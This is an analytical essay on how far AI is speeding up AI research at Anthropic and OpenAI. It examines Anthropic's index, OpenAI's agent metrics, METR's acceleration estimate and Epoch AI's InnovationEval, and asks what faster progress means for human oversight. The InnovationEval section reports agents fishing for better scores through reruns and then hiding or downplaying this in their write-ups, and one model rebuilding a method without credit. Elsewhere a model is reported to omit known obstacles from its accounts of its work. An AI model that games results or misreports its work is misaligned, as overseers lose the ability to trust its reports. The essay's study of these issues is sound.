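The 80% share and the eightfold rise look odd together. If Claude wrote 80% of eight times as much code, the remaining 20% would be 1.6 times an engineer's entire output in 2024. People who have handed most of their coding to Claude are unlikely to be writing 60% more code themselves, so some of that remainder must be Claude's work that the tracking missed, or code that other software generated.

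Lines of code overstate progress because AI makes it easy to write code that nobody would otherwise have written. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but no one would have spent four years on them, so they didn't move research forward by four years. A post on Redwood Research's blog guessed that engineers whose AI wrote 90% of their code would be less than twice as productive, since much of the extra code has little value. One reader questioned this because the measure would count only code that engineers had committed to the relevant repositories.

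Anthropic's estimate of its research speed is also modest. In its August 2026 Risk Report, the company said that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). That speedup is smaller than the eightfold increase in code and the fourfold gain in output that research staff estimated in March.

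Anthropic and Redwood Research disagree about how much faster staff must work to double the pace of progress. Anthropic estimated that it would take a productivity gain about ten times the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes this to mean roughly a fortyfold gain and argues that about fivefold would be enough. If so, a true fourfold gain would already put Anthropic close to doubling its pace. METR's October assessment examines that speed-up directly. The June code figures cannot resolve the disagreement because, as Tom's Hardware pointed out, Anthropic published no breakdown separating AI's contribution to better models from that of compute, data and human research.

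### What "leads" leaves to people

At AL4 a person can still correct the work and refuse to approve it. But the definition doesn't require that person to understand the work, so a task counts as AL4 whether they review it closely or only glance at the test results before approving it. If the whole staff switched from close reviews to glances, people would lose influence but the index would stay at 26%.

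According to Inc. Russia's account of Anthropic's study of its own workforce, agents' total working hours overtook people's in March and were six times as high by August. Even a non-technical employee would need half the working day to read everything their agents produce, so people probably give many approvals after reading only part of the work.

The study also found that agents spent 80% of the time in Claude sessions waiting for a person to reply. So people still make many decisions that agents need before they can proceed. But the waiting gives the company a reason to let agents continue without asking, much as slow code review gives it a reason to review less.

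The index is more informative about who directs the work, but only if readers know which tasks Claude leads. Wheatley describes the danger as a shift from AI that collaborates to AI that makes the more consequential decisions, such as the direction of research. Epoch AI's categories, and its separate entries for tasks that need taste, would let Anthropic report whether Claude leads only debugging and routine tests or also chooses the training recipes.

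### Extending the trend

A straight line from 1% in February to 26% in August rises by just over four percentage points a month and reaches 100% around February 2028. An S-shaped (logistic) curve through the same two points passes 90% around February 2027. Two data points are not enough to tell which curve is right. The logistic curve is also very sensitive to the starting value, which Anthropic gives only as below 1%. If the February figure was 0.1%, the curve would pass 90% within four months of August.

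Both calculations are about AL4, where people still approve the results, so Claude could lead every task at Anthropic without having built a successor on its own. The index can't be used to project a trend toward full autonomy, because the share at AL5 was still zero.

Epoch AI hopes that a better version of its ratings could one day support forecasts, but it sees several obstacles. Nobody knows which tasks AI would have to automate to set off an intelligence explosion. Some human tasks, such as writing memos that summarise results, may disappear if AI systems share information in other ways. AI might also make progress by methods so unlike human research that a list of today's tasks would miss them.

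The zero at AL5 is only limited reassurance, because research could accelerate substantially before AI fully automates it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticised the argument in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report for overlooking this possibility.

An unnamed contact at Anthropic told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI would surpass human researchers in nine months. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's Index Does Not Test Whether AI Will Beat Researchers* (2026), the contact gave no details of the model, the test or the evidence, and the index does not test the claim. The index records how a company divides its work, and a company can let Claude lead a task because it is cheaper or faster than a researcher, even if it is no better.

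Anthropic's June report is more explicit about its assumptions. Progress could stall if models' research judgment does not improve with more compute and data, or if chips and energy run short. If AI keeps taking over the execution of research while people choose its direction, efficiency gains would compound. Anthropic thinks the evidence points to this second scenario. Full self-improvement would require models to acquire research judgment too, which Anthropic considers plausible because models have learned other skills that once seemed out of reach, such as explaining why a joke is funny.

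Anthropic also expects its figures to shift if companies coordinate to slow frontier development, so slower growth in the index in 2027 would not necessarily mean that Claude had reached the limit of how much research it can lead.

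## OpenAI's reports on what its agents do and where the ideas come from

OpenAI published two reports on its own research, on 6 September and 18 November 2026. Anthropic's index rates how people and Claude divide each task, while OpenAI measured how long its coding agents run and estimated how often they finish a task. In November it also asked researchers to say who had thought of the main ideas behind its newest models. Of all these figures, their answers come closest to measuring who directs the work.

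OpenAI also said in September that it had met a goal it set a year earlier, to build an "automated research intern". This is a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI now wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

### Agent-workdays and spending

An agent-workday is eight hours of running time by one agent. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked. The count includes subagents, which other agents start to handle parts of a task, and many of these run at once. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains, 3.1 agent-workdays means 24.8 hours of combined running time across all agents per eight-hour human day. Hours an agent spends on a dead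 end count as much as hours it spends fixing a fault.

In November OpenAI used a different unit. Each researcher ran 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day in October, 11 times as many as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). Calendar days include weekends, when agents can run but most people are off. If 5.7 is an average over all seven days and researchers work five of them, the October equivalent of the August figure is

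5.7 × 7 / 5 ≈ 8

agent-workdays per human workday, or more than twice as many as in August. A researcher who did nothing but supervise would then have one hour for each eight hours of agent work. More than two thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once by mid-October, and more than a tenth ran at least 16, according to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

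The dollar value of researchers' agent use also rose, measured at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers rather than at its own costs. The median researcher used just over $600 a day in mid-August, $1,500 in September and $2,400 in October. Researchers at the 90th percentile used $11,000 a day in September, about seven times the median, and $23,000 in October, nearly ten times the median. If the gap keeps widening, a small group of heavy users will direct a growing share of the agents' work.

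OpenAI also asked 101 members of its research organisation what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. In another poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest internal model to a mid-career engineer using a 2024 model. These choices were hypothetical, but the colleagues researchers would give up could also review the agents' work.

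So far the extra running time has not produced a matching rise in experiments. In August the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since tracking began in January 2025, although OpenAI's compute had also grown. Grendel1209 (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, observed in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that OpenAI's charts show this number had almost levelled off by November while token use soared. Grendel1209 considers this a reason to doubt METR's higher estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic. The difference in the rate of improvement is also modest on OpenAI's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks in one score. OpenAI's models have improved by 16.4 points a year on its version since August 2025, while frontier models have improved by 14 points a year on Epoch AI's original since late 2024. OpenAI cautions that its models score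 higher on its own version.

One possible reason for the levelling off is a shortage of compute, since agents can prepare more experiments than the available chips can run. If so, choosing which experiments to run matters more than before, and OpenAI says people still make that choice.

### Success by length and kind of task

OpenAI uses an AI classifier to estimate its agents' success. In the September study, the classifier sorted tasks by how long they would take a person and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which makes the remaining judgments more reliable but may exclude the open-ended work where people most need to know how agents perform.

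Between March and October, the share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours. So in October, agents working alone still failed at about two thirds of the longer tasks. This is consistent with the claim about the research intern only because OpenAI defines an intern as working under human direction.

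The results also varied widely by kind of task.

| Task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users) | 25% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds figures for broader categories between August and October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. The 29% for environments is the most relevant to human influence. An environment contains the tasks a model practises on and the means of scoring them, so whoever builds it helps decide which behaviour training strengthens. Agents still needed help with most of the work on environments, but an agent can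 shape an environment considerably without finishing it alone.

These rates can rise without any improvement in the models, because researchers choose which tasks to delegate. Suppose researchers delegate only monitoring tasks, where agents succeed 79% of the time, and serving-code tasks, where they succeed 25% of the time. If monitoring grew from 10% to 40% of the delegated tasks, the overall success rate would rise from about 30% to about 47% with no change in either rate. Grouping tasks by length doesn't solve this, since a three-hour monitoring job and a three-hour coding job fall in the same group.

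Researchers who trust a better model may instead give it harder work, which holds the success rate down and hides some of the improvement. OpenAI acknowledges that changes in delegation may explain part of the rise. It could measure that part by recalculating October's rate with March's mix of tasks, or by giving each new model the same set of old tasks.

### What human intervention shows

OpenAI also reported in September that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the preceding six months. The September success rates therefore include work that people rescued or redirected, and are not comparable with the November rates for agents working alone.

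An intervention shows that someone was following the work closely enough to change it, but not how much they changed. Supplying a missing file and rejecting the whole experimental design each count as one intervention. OpenAI's figure also covers only tasks that succeeded, so it would miss a researcher's decision to abandon a task because the agent was pursuing a bad idea, which is a clear use of human control.

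A fall in interventions is even harder to interpret, because people often learn about problems from the agent's own account of its work. thezvi points out in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting what it had done. A researcher running 16 agents has little time to check those reports. Researchers could therefore intervene less often after a new model arrives because they hear about fewer of the problems. OpenAI lists misleading accounts of experiments among the ways a model could corrupt research that later decisions depend on.

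TechRadar reports that OpenAI's researchers already see work that looks finished but needs substantial correction. An AI classifier, like a hurried researcher, could mistakenly count such work as a success.

### Who supplied the main ideas

Success rates and interventions describe how agents carry out work that someone has already chosen. For the November report, OpenAI also asked researchers which ideas had been central to two recent models and where those ideas came from. The models were GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the day of the report. The table gives the researchers' answers as Infobae reports them. Post-training covers the stages after pretraining, including reinforcement learning, and Codex is OpenAI's coding agent.

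| Team | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | All main ideas came from people, and models helped implement them | Researchers developed some ideas in conversation with Codex |
| Post-training | All came from people | All came from people |
| Safety monitoring | All came from people | All came from people |

The only change was in pretraining, where one researcher credited Codex with identifying key insights while working with it. A second researcher said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a modification.

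This comparison relies on very few people's accounts. The 101 staff in the survey and the 28 in the poll answered questions about how valuable agents are, not about where ideas came from. The evidence of a change between the two models comes mainly from those two pretraining researchers. Their accounts are enough to show that Codex made an important contribution at least once, but not to estimate its share of the ideas.

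Even if every other team said that all its ideas came from people, that would not rule out a sizeable AI contribution either. If a team named 20 ideas, chosen at random from all those that mattered, and every one came from a person, the true share from AI could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. In practice, researchers name the ideas they remember and consider important rather than a random sample, and they may remember their own contributions better than a suggestion from Codex.

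It is also unclear what counts as supplying an idea. Suppose a researcher proposes a new way to order the training data, and it fails in a small test. Codex suggests changing one step, the revised method works, and a manager approves a large run with it, which means it will affect the next model. A survey that asks only where the idea came from would credit the researcher and miss what Codex and the manager contributed.

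The manager's decision matters most for human influence, provided that the manager can tell a good proposal from a bad one. People can direct research by choosing among ideas that an AI model suggested, much as the head of a laboratory can by choosing among students' proposals. Their influence weakens if they can no longer judge the ideas, or if they approve whatever the model recommends. Chan, Padarath and colleagues proposed a survey of high-stakes decisions that would record the manager's decision, which a list of ideas and who suggested them leaves out.

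OpenAI's researchers think they still judge ideas better than the agents do. Several said that the agents lack "research taste" and produce "AI slop" that people have to review closely before trying it at a larger scale. But one pretraining researcher had no confidence that the human advantage would last long. Pretraining is also the one area where researchers credited Codex with some of the ideas.

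It isn't clear why pretraining changed first. Ideas may be easier to test there, because researchers can measure how well a network predicts text, while judging a model's conduct takes more interpretation. The people who work most directly on how the successor behaves still attributed every main idea to a person. This is good evidence that people were directing that part of the work in late 2026, but we can learn little from it about how faithfully agents and AI graders carried out the ideas.

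The September breakdown divided agents' output into the six phases on Epoch AI's task list. High-level planning was a minimal fraction of that output. In January, the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring training runs.

The small share for planning is consistent with what researchers said about GPT-6 Astra, but counting tokens would probably also miss the contributions they described for GPT-6.2 Astra. A suggestion that rescues an idea might take 250 tokens, or 0.05% of the 500,000 that Chan, Winter and colleagues count as a researcher's working day.

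Because agents now provide more technical help, researchers at OpenAI take fewer questions to their colleagues. Several teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team ended its sessions so it could concentrate on improving its systems. Posts also declined in one of the main internal support channels, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. Researchers probably get answers faster from agents. But the engineers who ran office hours also learned there what was going wrong across the company, and they now hear less about it.

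OpenAI could attribute ideas much more reliably. Researchers could name the main ideas when a change enters the main training run, before anyone knows how well the model will turn out. Staff who had not worked on the project could then search the agents' logs for the first appearance of each idea and record who approved it. If OpenAI asked the same questions for every model, evidence of a trend would no longer depend on a couple of recollections.

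### InnovationEval

Attribution shows who supplies ideas now, but not whether agents could supply them alone, since researchers may keep proposing ideas after a model becomes able to do so. Epoch AI tested that ability directly with InnovationEval. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarised the first results in October.

The test starts with a recent machine-learning method that people invented and the model has never seen. An agent must then come up with a method, not necessarily the same one, that improves performance by as much. It has to do the whole project itself, from thinking of ideas to programming, running experiments and deciding what to try next. For the first version, Epoch AI chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a post-training technique in which a model learns from its own mistakes.

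Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each received 3,000 GPU-hours (hours of use of one AI chip), a strong existing method to beat, and no internet access. The main result is the share of SDPO's improvement that an agent achieved:

share = (agent's score − baseline score) / (SDPO's score − baseline score)

If the baseline scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, for example, an agent whose method scored 51.5 would have achieved 15% of the gain.

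On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35%. But its method made training much slower, and when Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of time, the share fell to 15%. Even that small gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both agents made their results look better than they were by repeating almost identical training runs and keeping the best scores. Scores from identical runs differ by chance, so the best of many will look good even if the method does nothing. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. In the invented example, a useless method would then seem to achieve 15% of SDPO's gain. Owen and Bye excluded such improvements from their assessment.

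The transcripts show that both agents recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its own as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also presented the methods as more original than they were. Owen and Bye had to check each result themselves, and they point out that this reduces the value of handing research to AI.

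While Epoch AI was finishing the study, newer models came out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra searched the code it was given for the method's name, and scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO without acknowledging the source. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several disappointing experiments. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result, so the agents had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as finding one.

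This supports the claim by OpenAI researchers that people supplied the ideas for GPT-6 Astra, but a single innovation is a narrow basis for a general conclusion. SDPO is a post-training method, while the contributions that researchers credited to Codex were in pretraining. Codex also made those contributions in conversation with specialists, who could discard its weak suggestions and develop the useful ones. InnovationEval tests agents working alone, so a model could score poorly on it and still influence a successor through the people it works with.

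SDPO is also a demanding standard because it is an idea that worked, and many human projects fail and never become papers. A fairer comparison would be to give experienced researchers the same baseline and 3,000 GPU-hours, and count how often they came close to SDPO's gains. If most also reached only 15%, the agents' result would look much less like a weakness specific to AI.

Epoch AI plans to expand the test and repeat it. It will need new papers, because a paper stops being a fair test once a model has learned about it in training. But some innovations are harder to match than others, so if agents achieved 40% of the gains from a different paper next year, they might have become better at research or the new paper might have been easier. Epoch AI could tell these explanations apart by using several papers in each round and running older models on the new ones.

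## METR's estimate of how fast AI is speeding up AI development at Anthropic

METR tried to measure what AI's work achieves by estimating how much faster Anthropic's models were improving, whereas Anthropic's index and OpenAI's reports measure how much work AI does. METR studied Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its assessment on 5 November. It asked whether progress had sped up, how much of the increase came from using AI in research, and whether any bottleneck was likely to stop progress from speeding up further.

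Most METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They attributed most of the increase to AI. Some disagreement remained within the team, according to METR's summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German.

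### The evidence METR had

thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of what it received. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then does the same.) The list includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, spending on agents, and records that attribute advances to particular members of staff. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff, on topics agreed in advance that excluded the most sensitive matters. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information from METR itself, in addition to what it redacted from the public version.

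METR relied especially on two Anthropic researchers, who collected data, did analysis and commented on METR's work. METR considered them the people best informed about measuring acceleration at the company, but relying on them meant that employees of the company under study shaped some of the evidence. However, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, because research returns diminish and progress depends heavily on growth in compute. They changed their minds after seeing the data, so they were probably not just confirming what they already believed.

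### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Any single benchmark stops being useful once models score near the top, so METR used the AECI, which combines many benchmarks of different difficulty. The AECI is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

The Epoch index gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

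where a describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A program then searches for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores at once.

Suppose a is 1 for two tests. An old model scores 50% on the easy test, so the model's capability and the test's difficulty can both be set to 0. A newer model scores 88% on the easy test and 12% on the hard one, which puts its capability at 2 and the hard test's difficulty at 4. The latest model scores 50% on the hard test, so its capability is 4. The old and latest models never took the same test, but they can be compared because the newer model took both.

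The index's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, and changing them would not affect the ratio between two rates of progress. But comparing rates this way assumes that a point represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. If points became easier to gain near the top, for instance because developers had trained their models specifically for newer benchmarks, the index would overstate how much progress had accelerated.

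### Estimating a change of slope

If models improve at a steady rate, their index scores form a straight line when plotted against time. A simple way to estimate an acceleration is to fit a line with a bend in it:

score = s + b × t + c × max(0, t − T)

Here t is time in years, s is the starting score and T is the date of the bend. The score rises by b points a year before the bend and by b + c afterwards, so the new rate is (b + c)/b times the old one. METR estimated this ratio at 1.9 for Anthropic since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

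A bent line will always fit past data at least as well as a straight one, even if the bend is only noise. Analysts can guard against this by fitting each curve to part of the data and testing how well it predicts the rest. Epoch AI did this in April 2026 with data from 2023 onward, and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of its four measures. The best fit used separate lines for reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, and for other models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other curves fitted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not give a precise rate.

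Reasoning models first appeared in late 2024, within the period METR used as its baseline. The acceleration METR found a year later is therefore probably in addition to any speedup from those models' arrival.

METR also said it would not be surprised if the true rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the old one. This wider range is a judgment that takes in the rest of the evidence, while the confidence interval covers only uncertainty in fitting the scores. The table shows how long Anthropic would need at each rate to make what used to be a year's progress.

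| Rate compared with before October 2025 | Where the figure comes from | Months to make a year's progress at the old rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | Low end of METR's judgment | 9.2 |
| 1.5 | Low end of the confidence interval | 8.0 |
| 1.9 | METR's estimate from the index | 6.3 |
| 2.8 | High end of the confidence interval | 4.3 |
| 3.0 | High end of METR's judgment | 4.0 |

At 1.9 times its old rate, Anthropic makes nearly two years of its earlier progress in twelve months. If the rate stayed at that level, the company would make the same amount of progress in 2027 and again in 2028, without speeding up further. An intelligence explosion requires the rate itself to keep rising. METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently increased further, but a single change in a trend isn't enough to tell whether the increase will continue.

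### A steeper trend or a single jump

The philosopher Toby Ord interprets the scores differently. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, considers his interpretation the strongest objection to METR's result. Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and such runs usually bring a one-off gain. After allowing for that gain, Ord finds that the rate is only about 1.4 times the old one.

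For example, suppose the index had been rising by 10 points a year and then rose by 19 in one year. If a single large training run added five of those points, the underlying rate would be 14 points a year, or 1.4 times the old rate. The forecast for the next year would be 14 points instead of 19, unless another such run took place.

If Mythos was a one-off jump, later models should improve at the old rate from a higher starting point, but if it marked a lasting change, they should keep improving at the faster rate. thezvi concedes that the public models alone are compatible with a one-off jump, but argues that the scores of newer internal models rule it out. METR included three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October. Adding the newer models raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports. The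 earlier figure came from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5. Three models in so short a period are useful evidence but cannot establish a long-term trend.

METR also repeated its analysis with other statistical methods, different benchmarks and some models left out, and almost every version gave a rate of about two. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, says the scores were only the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic allowed it to publish, not the main reason for its conclusion. METR says the unpublished evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. Ord's lower figure remains reasonable for readers without access to that evidence.

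Anthropic's acceleration also looks smaller when its models are compared with those of other companies instead of its own earlier models. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that rivals may have tuned their models more closely to the tests. A company that is catching up can adopt methods that already work elsewhere, which is easier than discovering them. The economist Karthik Tadepalli examined the comparison using public data. He expected to cast doubt on METR's finding but was convinced by it.

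### Why more compute does not explain the increase

Anthropic was already increasing the compute it used to train its models before October 2025, so compute could explain the faster progress since then only if its growth had sped up. METR had figures for training compute in many areas of Anthropic's work, and says it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

Suppose that half of the old 10 points a year came from growth in compute and half from everything else, such as better algorithms and data. If compute still contributed five points, the other sources must have risen from five points to 14 to give a total of 19. They would have to contribute almost three times as much for the overall rate to nearly double.

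METR's finding does not fully address Ord's point, because compute can grow at a steady average rate even if a company spends much of it on one unusually large run. If average growth has not changed, smaller gains should follow the gain from that run, and the scores of later models will show whether they do.

### How METR arrived at AI's share

METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, but stresses that this figure is very uncertain. Anthropic is now improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before. If the effects of the different causes add together, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and without it the rate would still be about 1.2 times the old one.

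METR reached its estimate partly by considering other causes. Rodriguez reports that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but could not explain why it lasted. METR also thinks causes other than AI probably contributed a lot to the acceleration in late 2025, and that AI's contribution has grown since.

The acceleration began at about the time Claude became able to write code unaided for hours, which fits this account. Some of Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI had sped up their own areas considerably. One said the company had found promising directions because people could give Claude ten ideas and see which worked. METR also heard of early signs that Claude could make major contributions to several parts of the training process on its own.

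This evidence is not enough to establish a figure as specific as 80%, though it gives much better support to the claim that AI is a major cause. Two changes can happen together without one causing the other, and ruling out other explanations works only if all of them have been considered. Anthropic removed most of METR's reasoning on this point. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agrees with many of METR's conclusions but says it is hard to know exactly how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

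### Reports of twelvefold productivity

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. METR took these figures from informal Slack polls and considered them very weak evidence. People had put little effort into their answers, and a gain for one person does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

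Suppose staff spend five weeks of a ten-week project working and the other five waiting for training runs to finish. If AI makes the staff 12 times as fast, their work takes less than half a week, but the waiting time stays the same. The project now takes about 5.4 weeks, which is 1.8 times as fast. The employees' reports would be accurate but a poor measure of the company's overall speed.

People may also be wrong about their own productivity. In a 2025 randomised controlled trial by METR, experienced open-source developers working on their own software took 19% longer when they used AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. The trial tested tools from early 2025, so its result shouldn't be used as an estimate for late 2026, but it is still a good reason to distrust impressions of speed that nobody has checked against measured times.

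METR started a new trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, but could not trust the results, as it explains in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Developers expected so much help from AI that fewer were willing to do tasks without it. METR was therefore probably missing the most active AI users, whose gains may have been the largest. It had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which put some people off. Other developers told METR that they now chose different kinds of tasks, ones that AI does well.

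METR expects these problems to get worse as the tools improve. The best productivity experiments need people who will work without AI, and they become harder to find as the tools become more useful. This could also weaken human influence, because developers who won't work without AI for an experiment may find it hard to stop using it if they later have reason to distrust the models.

Surveys are easier to run, but their results depend on the questions. In a METR survey published in May 2026, 349 technical workers estimated that AI had raised the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times, though METR doubted the gain was that large. In a separate analysis, METR distinguished gains on old tasks, gains on new tasks and gains in value. These can differ widely because people use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped, including much of Anthropic's extra code.

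That same month METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about its models, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR's criticisms concerned the sample size, the wording and detail of the questions, and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. Anthropic also relied on internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration, and METR had seen some of this non-public evidence through other work with the company. By November METR had a much stronger basis for a judgment because it could compare what staff reported with model scores and compute.

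Careful surveys may still be worthwhile. Redwood Research considers them one of the best current ways to learn how much AI speeds up work inside a company, particularly when the models are not public. It criticized Anthropic for publishing almost nothing about how it carried out an earlier survey. Self-reported gains have also risen very quickly. The median among heavy users was twofold in late 2025, according to a discussion that wunan posted on LessWrong, and the average for the best internal model was twelvefold by October 2026. The groups and questions differed, so the comparison is loose, but an increase this large probably reflects some real change in how useful the models are.

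Another estimate of individual productivity starts from Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged code. Kwa, a researcher at METR, put this figure into several standard economic models (Kwa 2026). If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, all the models imply that coding agents alone make a researcher more than twice as productive. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion. Even if Kwa is right, doubling each researcher's output would not double Anthropic's progress while experiments still had to wait for compute.

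### What could make the estimate wrong

The AECI covers tasks whose results are easy to check. Developers can train models on such tasks with automatic grading, so models may improve faster on them than on work with vague goals or slow feedback. METR therefore limits its main conclusion to well-specified tasks, which rarely include choosing a research direction or judging whether a model is safe.

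The index may also miss real progress. METR found that improvement on mathematics benchmarks had not sped up much, even while AI was helping to solve problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades. A test made of problems with known answers can measure little of this progress.

METR's baseline is also uncertain. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. If the typical rate were 13 points a year instead of the 10 in the earlier example, 19 points a year would be about 1.5 times the typical rate. METR adds that it may have given too little weight to causes other than AI, but it may also have underestimated how much progress will speed up as AI takes over more research tasks.

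METR found no evidence that algorithms, data, or compute for training and experiments will be a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months. But it changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information, and it is not confident in its current view. The finding weakens the sceptics' argument that progress will soon run into a limit, but it doesn't settle the longer-term question of whether experiments will need ever more compute as models grow.

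### Speed and human influence

Faster progress gives people less time to make decisions about each step. METR's study took 11 weeks, and at 1.9 times the old rate, Anthropic's models would have improved in that time as much as they used to in 21 weeks. If a board takes three months to decide whether a new capability needs stronger safeguards, the models will have made what used to be almost six months of progress before it acts.

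People could keep up if AI sped up their checking by the same factor. A safety test that used to take four weeks would have to take about two. Automated tests may speed up that much, but the parts of oversight that depend on human judgment may not, such as a committee's or regulator's review or a researcher's effort to understand an unexpected result.

However, the rate of progress doesn't show who makes the decisions. Researchers at one company might choose every experiment and use agents to run more of them, while at another company agents choose the experiments and staff approve whatever raises the scores. If both companies' models improved at the same speed, the index would be the same. It could even fall while people were losing influence, if a chip shortage slowed research as agents took over the planning.

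METR's interviews are more relevant here. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people and that fully autonomous contributions matter less, though METR saw signs that these would soon matter more. McCandlish also interprets METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. This suggests that people still directed most of Anthropic's research in October 2026. The researcher who described giving Claude ten ideas also described a process that people directed, since people supplied the ideas. But a team that chooses ideas by what works can make progress without knowing why an idea succeeded, so people can keep directing research while understanding less of it.

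METR saw records of which staff were responsible for which advances, and these could provide a more direct measure. If the records also covered models' contributions, they would show where ideas came from more reliably than the recollections of OpenAI's researchers.

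## How often new models arrive and how long people have to examine each one

If Anthropic's models now improve 1.9 times as fast as before, people have less time to examine each one before a better one replaces it. The simplest way to track that time is to count the days between releases, because companies announce the dates. But the result depends heavily on which releases are counted, and this method leaves out models that a company uses only internally.

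### The public record since 2024

The table lists main releases, meaning newly named general-purpose models that were their maker's most capable, or the new top of its flagship line. It leaves out cheaper versions, updates under an existing name, and high-compute editions such as o3-pro. Each date is for the model's first broad release, counting public previews, though some customers had access earlier. The numbers in brackets are days since the company's previous main release. The dates come from Anthropic's *Release notes*, Google's developer changelog, Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* and, for most of the OpenAI and older Claude models, an Epoch AI table.

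| Period | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan–Jun 2024 | Claude 3 Opus, 4 Mar; Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 20 Jun (108) | GPT-4o, 13 May | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 9 Apr |
| Jul–Dec 2024 | None | o1-preview, 12 Sep (122); o1, 5 Dec (84) | None |
| Jan–Jun 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 24 Feb (249); Opus 4, 22 May (87) | o3, 16 Apr (132) | Gemini 2.0 Pro, 5 Feb (302); 2.5 Pro, 25 Mar (48) |
| Jul–Dec 2025 | Opus 4.1, 5 Aug (75); Sonnet 4.5, 29 Sep (55); Opus 4.5, 24 Nov (56) | GPT-5, 7 Aug (113); GPT-5.1, 13 Nov (98); GPT-5.2, 11 Dec (28) | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 Nov (238) |
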